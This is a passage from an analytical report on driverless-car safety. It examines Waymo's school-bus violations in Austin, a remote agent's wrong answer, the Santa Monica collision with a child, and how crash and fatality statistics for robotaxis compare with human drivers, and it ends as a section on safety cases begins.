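A common-mode failure occurs when several components fail for the same reason. Engineers usually apply the term to backups. For example, a second brake controller gives no protection against a programming error it shares with the first. Robotaxis are not backups for one another, but they run the same software, so they share its errors. According to the recall report, all 3,067 cars had the defect.

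A shared error changes the risk even when the average stays the same. Suppose that 1 human driver in 1,000 has a habit of moving off before a school bus has finished loading. Among 3,000 drivers, about three will have it. Now suppose that a software release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the same habit. The expected number of affected cars in a fleet of 3,000 is also three, but the real number is either zero or 3,000. The standard deviations are

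√(3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1.7 for the human drivers

3,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 95 for the fleet

A software release can introduce the same fault into every car at about the same time, which doesn't happen with human drivers. A long safe record under earlier releases is therefore weaker evidence about the next release than it seems.

Cars with the same software can also fail at the same time. During a mass power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos blocked streets and the company had to suspend service temporarily, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

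Because its cars share software, Waymo was also able to correct its whole fleet within 12 days. There is no comparable way to correct the thousands of human drivers who pass Austin's buses. Billy Riggs, who directs an autonomous vehicle research initiative at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that because Waymo can issue software patches, the fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice".

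### Why the correction did not hold

Five of the 19 violations are weak evidence for the district's claim that Waymo's fix failed. They came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, but all happened by 14 November, when some cars were probably still running the old software. They do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

The violations after 17 November, about five by mid-January by the district's count, are harder to explain. The recall most likely corrected one cause and left others. Waymo linked only 12 citations across all cities to the August release, but Austin alone recorded 19 violations that autumn, so at least seven of Austin's must have had a cause that the recall report does not cover.

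Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's director of transportation, told School Transportation News that some Waymos did not stop at all before passing a bus. The defect in the recall report affected cars that were already stopping or had stopped, so a car that never slowed probably had a different problem, perhaps in recognising the bus or its signals. According to The Verge, Peña later told a Senate hearing that Waymo was working with the district to "collect data on different lighting patterns and different conditions", which also suggests a recognition problem.

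In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two of its cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, according to Hafezizadeh. Testing in a parking lot can show whether the software recognises a particular bus, but it is hard to recreate there a bus half hidden by moving traffic on a six-lane road. Riggs, who looked into the Austin cases, said that they differed from one another and that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. If he was right, a single software patch was unlikely to stop the violations.

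Riggs is therefore right in a narrow sense. The fleet may never repeat the particular error from August 2025, but it can still pass school buses for other reasons.

NHTSA now also doubts that the fix worked. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the violations it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If the total includes all 19 of the earlier violations in Austin, at least 20 more must have happened after the fix.

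The violations continued after the fix, but the fact that most of them came after it does not mean that the fix made things worse. The repair was finished about two months after the faulty software's wide release, and NHTSA's announcement came nearly a year after the repair. Even if the weekly rate had fallen by half, most of the violations could still have come after the fix.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is the best evidence so far that its later changes worked, but schools were closed for part of that time, and some violations never lead to a citation. Waymo found the 22 September violation through its own monitoring, and nobody cited the company for it.

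### The remote agent's answer

On 12 January, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students, as the NTSB describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). No software patch for the August error could have prevented this incident.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo was coming the other way, on a road with no central divider. Events then ran as follows:

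1. The Waymo stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

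Six vehicles illegally passed the bus. Five had human drivers, and four of those drivers went before the Waymo did. But the Waymo had already stopped in the right place, and the children would have been safer if nobody had answered the question.

Unlike Cruise's software in San Francisco, Waymo's waited for human guidance, but that guidance was wrong. A rule that keeps a car stopped until a human has checked the scene depends on that person judging it correctly. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No", and it matters whether the agent had a poor view of the scene, too little time or too little training.

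A wrong "No" can send the car towards a child, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps it waiting until the bus leaves, perhaps for a minute. It would make sense to require more evidence for a "No".

Suppose the fleet sends agents 1,000 questions a week about real school buses with their signals on, and agents wrongly answer "No" to 1 in 200. Five cars a week would then pass a bus. If a second agent also had to answer "No", and the two made mistakes independently, the number would fall to one car in 40 weeks. The real gain would be smaller, because two agents looking at the same dim picture would not make mistakes independently. Alternatively, the software could reject a "No" whenever the car's cameras detect an extended stop arm, but this fails if the question was sent because the software could not make out the arm.

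NHTSA had already recognized that remote assistance might be part of the problem. On 3 December 2025, almost six weeks before the event on East Oltorf Street, it told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* to explain what role remote staff played when a car passed a stopped bus, and the criteria for letting it proceed.

### Are human drivers worse?

Defending Waymo's record in Austin, Peña said the company was confident that its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass the district's buses just over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's 24 violations are a tiny share.

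The comparison depends on how often Waymo's cars meet stopped buses. Over a school year of about 36 weeks, 7,000 violations come to about 194 a week. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week that autumn, or about 0.8 percent of the total. They did better than human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.8 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses its cars had met, but no answer seems to be public. Peña said only that the cars safely handle thousands of these encounters a week across the country.

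If Waymo is right about the comparison, the district's demand could have backfired, since some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass buses. But Waymo could have restricted its service without suspending it. It could have routed its cars away from known bus stops when children were waiting there, or kept any car that had stopped for a bus in place until the bus left. Such restrictions, like Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe, help regardless of what caused the error.

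### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica. It turned left into 24th Street and headed north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign by the school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She ran across the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. These details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

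The girl fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need an ambulance. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent, who also worked in Novi, called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road. This response is close to what Koopman recommended after the San Francisco crash.

Waymo says its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. The NTSB confirms that the car was going 17 mph and braked, but has not given an impact speed. If Waymo's figure is right, braking removed at least about 88 percent of the car's kinetic energy (1 − 6²/17²).

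### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo also said that, based on its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph.

Waymo published the model in 2022 as NIEON, which represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Its researchers fitted the model's reaction times to recordings of people in real crashes and near-crashes. The modelled driver starts to react when events contradict what they expected, so the reaction time depends on the situation. Waymo then used the model as a benchmark for its software in simulations of fatal crashes. The evidence that the model matches people is its fit to the recordings, since the simulations only compare the software with the model. How far that evidence applies in Santa Monica depends on how well the recordings covered children who run out from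 between cars.

The two impact speeds imply a difference in reaction time. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph but only 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, which takes 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. That advantage is plausible for a computer that monitors the road continuously. Waymo's benchmark is also demanding because it assumes an attentive driver, while real drivers sometimes look away.

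But the model describes how a driver reacts once the danger appears. "The same situation" seems to mean that the human was also driving at 17 mph at that moment, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly.

### What a slower car would have done

With constant braking over a fixed distance, a car loses a fixed amount of speed squared, whatever its starting speed. Waymo's figures give that amount as

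17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car that started at v would have stopped before the point of contact if v² was below 253, which means

v < √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

The same software would have avoided the girl if the car had been going just over 1 mph slower. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped in 89 percent (225/253) of the distance it had. The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. If Waymo had kept the car at 15 mph for another two seconds, it probably would not have hit her.

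(The car may well have obeyed the 15 mph limit. Speeding up from 15 to 17 mph in the few metres between the end of that zone and the start of braking would have taken an acceleration of only about 1 m/s².)

Slowing to 15 mph would not have been enough for a human. The next table shows roughly how fast each driver would have been going at the point of contact. The last three rows assume braking at 7 m/s², a reaction time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the Waymo, and a reaction time 0.3 seconds longer for the human.

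| Driver | Speed before braking | Speed at the point of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, according to Waymo | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, according to Waymo | 17 mph | About 14 mph |
| Waymo's car, if slower | 15 mph | Stops |
| Attentive human at the speed limit | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Attentive human, slower | 15 mph | 9 to 10 mph |
| Attentive human, slower still | 13 mph | Stops, or almost |

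A careful parent would therefore have had to drive at about 13 mph to be certain of doing better than the Waymo. Someone driving at the legal limit would have hit the girl before touching the brake. Riggs told KQED that Waymos, unlike many people, keep to the speed limit in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed.

The table leaves out the extra time a slower car gives a pedestrian to get out of its path. The girl was running from the car's left and had crossed most of its width when the right side of its front hit her. A car that arrived a few tenths of a second later might have missed her without stopping, as happened in most of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash.

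Waymo's claim therefore seems plausible, but it concerns the car's reaction, not whether 17 mph was too fast for that street at that time. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, several vehicles were double-parked, and the car had just dropped someone off at the school. A driver who knows all this can guess that a child may step out from the queue of cars, even when no child is visible there. In Dallas, according to Waymo, its software slowed for a man it could see, whereas in Santa Monica the reason to slow was that a child might be hidden from view.

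Driving a 200-metre block at 13 mph instead of 17 takes about eight seconds longer. That delay would be a nuisance on every street with a line of stopped cars, but it is worth accepting near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's choice of speed matters more than any single parent's because it applies to all its cars outside every school they pass.

### Where the investigations stand

NHTSA opened its investigation of the Santa Monica crash on 28 January 2026. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to the speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact. Waymo's model does not address whether the car was cautious enough. NHTSA does not seem to have published any findings.

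NHTSA has replaced the school bus investigation it began in October 2025 with a recall query, according to Bot Mutiny. The agency has to establish what caused the violations that occurred after the fix, and the query could lead to a further recall.

The NTSB is investigating both the bus violations and the Santa Monica crash. It released preliminary accounts of each on 3 March 2026 and has not yet named a probable cause for either. In January it expected the Austin investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put its report in early 2027.

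## What the crash statistics can and cannot show

The NTSB can explain why a Waymo hit a girl in Santa Monica, but investigating that crash can't show whether Waymos hit people more or less often than human drivers do. Answering that requires counting crashes and miles driven for both. Deaths are the rarest outcome, so comparing death rates requires the most miles.

### Deaths by kind of system

Any count depends on its rules, especially for driver assistance, where a person and a system share the driving.

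| Kind of system | Rule for inclusion | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test car | The ADS was driving, with an operator on board | Tempe 2018 | 1 |
| Driver assistance | The system was steering within the last few seconds, according to investigators, a court or the car's records | Williston 2016, Mountain View 2018, Delray Beach and Key Largo 2019, San Antonio and Philadelphia 2024, Anhui 2025 | At least 10 |
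| Driverless taxi | The car had no human driver and came into contact with a person or vehicle in the crash | San Francisco and Arizona 2025, Dallas 2026 | 3 |

Under the rules, a death counts if the system was in use, whether or not it caused the death. The count excludes two Tesla deaths from 2026. In Katy, the driver had overridden the software with the accelerator, and no public record seems to show that it was still steering. In Vallejo, the driver's statement is the only public evidence that FSD was on.

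The ten deaths with driver assistance are a minimum, because the table has only four fatal Tesla crashes and NHTSA's special investigations cover more than a dozen. Far more cars have driver assistance than the other two, so its higher death count doesn't show that it is the most dangerous of the three. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly attributes Tesla's large share of driver-assistance crash reports more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

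### What companies have to report

Most American figures come from crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that NHTSA wrote the order mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. The reports are poorly suited to comparing crash rates because companies don't have to report how many miles they drive or whether a human was supervising. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

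The reports also need a lot of cleaning. IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, removed hundreds of duplicates from the 2021 to 2024 reports, then dropped incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. Of the 736 crashes that remained, its researchers judged only 22 percent serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police.

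Trends in self-driving crash rates are hard to read because NHTSA changed what counts as a crash in 2025. Until then, a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot counted. The new damage threshold is closer to the one for human drivers. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo had about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, but part of that fall probably comes from the new threshold rather than better driving.

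Companies write these reports themselves, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports on the San Francisco crash. Under the order, companies also have to report only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet's deaths happen independently of one another, at an average rate of F per mile. The chance of driving n miles without any is

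P(no deaths) = e^(−F·n)

If that chance is very small, a death-free record is good evidence that the true rate is below F. For confidence C, the chance has to fall to 1 − C. Setting e^(−F·n) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C)/F

To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is lower than that of average drivers, a fleet must drive the distance in which average drivers would cause about three deaths without causing any, because −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.

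Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation in 2016 with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12.

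| Source of the rate | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock, 2016 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| NHTSA, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| NHTSA, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| National Safety Council, first half of 2026 | 1.12 | 267 million |

The full-year rate is the better basis because the first half of a year tends to be safer. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 in the first half and 1.15 in the second.

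Passing this test shows only that a fleet is less deadly than the average driver, perhaps by very little. Any deaths increase the required distance. After two deaths, the 3 in the calculation becomes 6.3, and the fleet needs a total of about 572 million miles, based on the 2025 death rate.

The formula also assumes a steady rate and independent deaths. Both assumptions are shaky for cars that all run the same software.

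### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its percentages and differences.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
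|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | About 58 | About 3 | 95 percent fewer |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82 percent fewer |

The difference is much too large to be luck, even though three is a small number. If crashes occur at random, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85 percent below 58.

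The reduction is greatest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles against 404 expected. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against 93 expected. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected.

These rear-end crashes show why the mix of crashes can mislead without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix for every company that reports to NHTSA, which requires no mileage but cannot measure crash rates. Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers do. They still make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers in the same areas, because Waymo's other kinds of crash are much further below the human rate.

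### How the human benchmark works

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of total mileage from the areas where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use and leaves out freeways. It then makes two adjustments.

The first adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. This favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy an airbag, where it probably understates the human rate.

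The second adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight in its centre, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2

If a robotaxi company does 70 percent of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same routes would average

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2

A fleet with 3.2 crashes per million miles would have about the same crash rate as the first benchmark and about half that of the second. The second benchmark is fairer, but it depends heavily on the company's model of where the risk is.

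Some differences remain, including time of day, which Waymo cannot adjust for because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too lenient or too strict depending on how much of Waymo's driving happens then.

Waymo also counts a crash as causing serious injury only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the severity "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report on a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's rates for Phoenix imply only one crash with serious injury or worse there since the service began, and that should be the fatal Arizona crash of 2025. The Scottsdale crash is therefore probably missing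 from the count, either because Waymo had no police report yet or because the police rated the injury as less severe. Even with ten missing crashes added, Waymo would have 13 against 58, or 78 percent fewer.

### The two fatal crashes

In January 2025, a crash involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed one person in San Francisco. Later that year in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, landed in the road and died. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either crash. It mentions only one other fatal crash involving a Waymo, the one in Dallas, which happened after the period the data cover. So the 271.3 million miles seem to include two fatal crashes, with one death in each.

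Waymo's two deaths in 271.3 million miles work out to about 0.74 per 100 million miles, a third below the American rate for 2025. But the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.7, so the true rate for Waymo's cars could be as low as a twelfth of the American average or more than twice as high as it.

If the fleet had the average death rate, about three deaths would be expected over this distance, but there would still be a 43 percent chance of two or fewer. Using state rates changes this only slightly. Arizona's rate is 1.50 and California's is 1.11, and weighting them by Waymo's mileage in each state raises the expected number to about 3.4.

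In January 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported the opposite result. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared Waymo's two fatal crashes with its 127 million miles and found more fatal crashes per mile than the average driver has. But that mileage was already out of date, because Waymo's total had reached 170.7 million by the end of December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

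| Miles | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| 170.7 million | 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 to 4.2 |
| 271.3 million | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 2.7 |

The same two deaths make Waymo look worse than human drivers in the first row and better in the last. Adding the Dallas death, with an estimated 293 million miles driven by then, would bring the rate back to about 1.0. Raifman accepts that a rate that changes this much with one death cannot show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. He and Philip Koopman both told Zipper that Waymo has not driven enough miles to tell, and Waymo agrees that this is true for deaths.

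Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around two billion miles. At the 2025 rate, average drivers would cause 22 deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars were involved in 11, the confidence interval would run from about 5 to 20, with its upper end just below the human figure. Two billion miles would be enough to confirm that Waymo had halved the death rate, but not enough to confirm a 10% reduction. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, its fleet would need another eight years to reach two billion, or less if it keeps growing.

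### Deaths per mile and vehicles per mile

Even the comparison of 0.74 with 1.10 mixes two kinds of rate. The American figure counts people killed, while the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes involving its cars. Waymo's crash count equals its death count only because each crash killed one person.

Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. There has been one death in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. But two vehicles were involved in a fatal crash over those 200 miles, or 1 per 100 miles. If one of the cars belonged to a robotaxi company, the company's record would be one fatal crash in 100 miles. Comparing that with the death rate of 0.5 per 100 miles would make its car seem twice as dangerous as the other, although both had the same record.

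The San Francisco crash is an extreme case. If each of the six or more vehicles had belonged to a different company, each company would have had a fatal crash on its record from the same single death.

For police-reported crashes of all kinds in 2022, Waymo gives national rates of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a ratio of about 1.8 vehicles per crash. If the same ratio held for fatal crashes, the expected number of fatal crashes involving Waymo cars would rise from three to about 5.4. The true ratio is probably lower, since many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle. Even if the expected number were 5.4, a fleet no safer than average would have roughly a 10 percent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. Raifman's comparison therefore set the expected number too low, but correcting it still doesn't show that Waymo's cars are less deadly than average.

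Mixing units can also make the company look better. The Los Angeles Times writes that Waymo estimates it has avoided injuries to 841 people, but Waymo's figure is for crashes, and a crash can injure one person or several.

The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes does not show that there are fewer deaths. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries in one category, partly because counting serious injuries alone would make a system whose crashes were mostly fatal look safer than it is. The two fatal crashes are probably among Waymo's three crashes in that category. For human drivers in the same areas, the death rate suggests that only about 5 to 10 percent of such crashes are fatal. Even at 10 percent, the chance that at least two of three crashes would be fatal is only about 3 percent.

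This pattern was noticed after the event in a tiny sample, so it may be chance. Waymo may also be missing some serious injuries for lack of police reports. Or its cars may already prevent most of the crashes they could cause or avoid, leaving those in which somebody else drives into them at speed. Waymo's simulations fit this last explanation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, but only 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. If that explanation is right, deaths will fall by less than serious injuries have.

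### Who does the counting

Waymo's employees did most of the analysis of its safety. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and that outsiders lack the raw data. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash list, mileage and benchmark data for anyone to check, and that its methods have passed peer review. Outsiders can use the published data to repeat the calculations, but the data do not include the cars' own recordings.

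Waymo (2026) reports on its website that Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, finds the consistency of the results across cities reassuring. Independent studies are stronger support, and a good one has been available since July 2026.

In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives and compared the police-reportable crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas and years. Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Its injury-crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as the 82 percent reduction Waymo itself reported.

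The results vary more by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little by 2024. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different things, since IIHS included crashes that only damaged property and its data stop in 2024. The injury figures deserve more weight in judging the risk of injury, but the 35 percent figure is a reason not to assume that all crashes have fallen by 90 percent.

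IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relied on crash reports that Waymo wrote and mileage data that Waymo supplied. Deliberately omitting a serious crash would be risky, because the police, hospitals and insurers usually have records of it too. The researchers also had to judge each crash narrative by hand, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

Insurance claims are a check that does not depend on crash reports. Waymo (2024) describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, against 78 expected from human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, against 26. The expected figures were based on more than 500,000 claims. The study is only partly independent because Waymo collaborated on it. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent.

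### Which drivers and which roads

The average driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo defends this benchmark as the status quo, which is reasonable for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. A careful driver choosing between her own car and a robotaxi needs a comparison with sober, attentive driving, but no one records how many miles people drive in that state.

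There are two partial answers. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with cars from 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment, and still found that Waymo had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Careful drivers would need to have 85 percent fewer serious crashes than average to match even the pessimistic end of Waymo's range, which is a demanding standard, though some may well meet it.

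Koopman points to a different problem, that robotaxis often drive empty. In California, Waymos carry no passengers for about half their mileage. A Waymo that is empty half the time and has one passenger the other half carries 0.5 people on average. A taxi with a driver and the same passengers carries 1.5, so the same crashes would hurt three times as many people inside it. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty Waymo.

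Trips with no one in the car must account for some of the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain most of it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82 percent. Being empty also doesn't make a car less dangerous to pedestrians.

The roads Waymo's cars have driven on limit the results more. Liu points out that they are mostly urban streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Since the benchmark also excludes freeways, the comparison is fair for surface streets, but it provides almost no evidence about freeways, where a stopped car is in much greater danger and impacts have more energy. It also provides almost no evidence about snow, which hardly ever falls in the five areas. These gaps matter now because Waymo has started to drive on freeways and plans to enter many more cities.

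### Software that keeps changing

Waymo's figures count all 271.3 million miles equally, whichever software was driving. Liu doubts the sense of pooling a first version with a third. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad release could make a safe car deadly within days. Waymo answers that recent software accounts for most of the total because the fleet has grown quickly, and that splitting the data would leave too little in each part.

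Waymo's answer is right about deaths but no longer right about serious injuries. By the end of March 2026, its figures implied about three serious crashes, compared with 50 expected at the average human rate. Three months later, the expected number had risen by about eight, to 58, while the implied number was still three. The quarter therefore had no serious crashes, or one if the Scottsdale crash belongs in it. A fleet that crashed at the average human rate would have only a 0.3 percent chance of one or none, so Waymo could publish a meaningful result for serious crashes every quarter. Even at that rate, a quarter's driving would produce only about 0.6 deaths, so a quarter without any would not show that the fleet was safer than human drivers.

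A quarter may still contain several software releases, and a dangerous one could cause harm within a week. Injury rates also miss hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, such as Waymo's illegal passing of school buses in Austin. Frequent figures would reveal a lasting decline in safety, but they could not replace testing before each release.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company cannot claim its car is safe without explaining how much help the car gets from remote staff. The crash rate measures the car and its remote staff together. That is fine for a passenger, who gets both, but the rate could change if Waymo hired fewer remote staff per car.

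### Crashes that are someone else's fault

Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touches one of its cars, moving or stopped, regardless of fault. The Scottsdale crash would count even though Waymo's car was waiting at a red light. The human benchmark also includes crashes regardless of fault, so the comparison is consistent in this respect. Counting every crash also avoids letting a company decide whether its own cars were to blame.

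The approach probably understates how well Waymo's cars drive. In the IIHS study, they rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. The first figure depends mainly on the robotaxi and the second mainly on the driver behind, so a count that combines them hides some of the difference. The 40 percent reduction also eases the old worry about needless braking, which would be expected to get robotaxis hit from behind more often than human drivers.

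Waymo's crash rate leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not list untouched vehicles either. This omission works in Waymo's favour. If a driver swerves around a Waymo stopped in the road and hits a cyclist, the crash is not counted. A few such crashes would barely change the total of 183 crashes with injuries, but they could greatly increase the total of two with deaths.

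### If robotaxis add traffic

Total crashes can rise even when crashes per mile fall, if people drive more. Zipper gives the example of driverless cars that have 20 percent fewer crashes per mile but lead people to drive 30 percent more. Total crashes would then rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel its benefit, which understates its case. If its cars have 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive about 5.6 miles (1/0.18) for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But this applies only when a robotaxi replaces a car. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train trip adds risk however well the robotaxi drives.

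### Tesla's robotaxis

Waymo's results don't apply to its competitors. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in the summer of 2025, and *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports 14 crashes by mid-January 2026. The news site Electrek calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles driven, which is nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers.

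This estimate could be too high or too low. The 800,000 miles are paid miles, which exclude driving without passengers. If Tesla's cars were empty for half their mileage, as Waymo's are in California, the true rate would be half as high. Most of the cars also had a Tesla employee on board who could intervene, so the estimate may understate how often the software would crash without supervision.

The crashes were mostly minor. The latest five included a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph and a bus hitting a stationary car. If only 22 percent of all Tesla's reported crashes were serious enough for a police report, the share IIHS found for other companies, Tesla had about three such crashes. That is 3.8 per million miles, compared with 3.3 for human drivers nationally. But the reporting threshold rose in 2025, so Tesla's share should be higher than 22 percent. If it were 50 percent, the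 rate would be almost nine per million miles.

Waymo is a better comparison for Tesla than human drivers are, because both companies report crashes under the same order. Waymo's rate in 2026 is below six reported crashes per million miles. Tesla's is 17.5 per million paid miles, or roughly nine per million total miles if it drove half of them without paying passengers. Tesla's supervised cars therefore seem to crash more often than Waymo's driverless ones, but the size of the difference can't be determined unless Tesla publishes its total mileage and separates the supervised miles from the rest.

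## Safety cases and the rules for putting driverless cars on the road

Waymo's crash record is evidence about software that has already driven millions of miles, but the decision to let a new release carry passengers has to be made before it has a record of its own. Developers increasingly base that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

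### A small branch of a safety case

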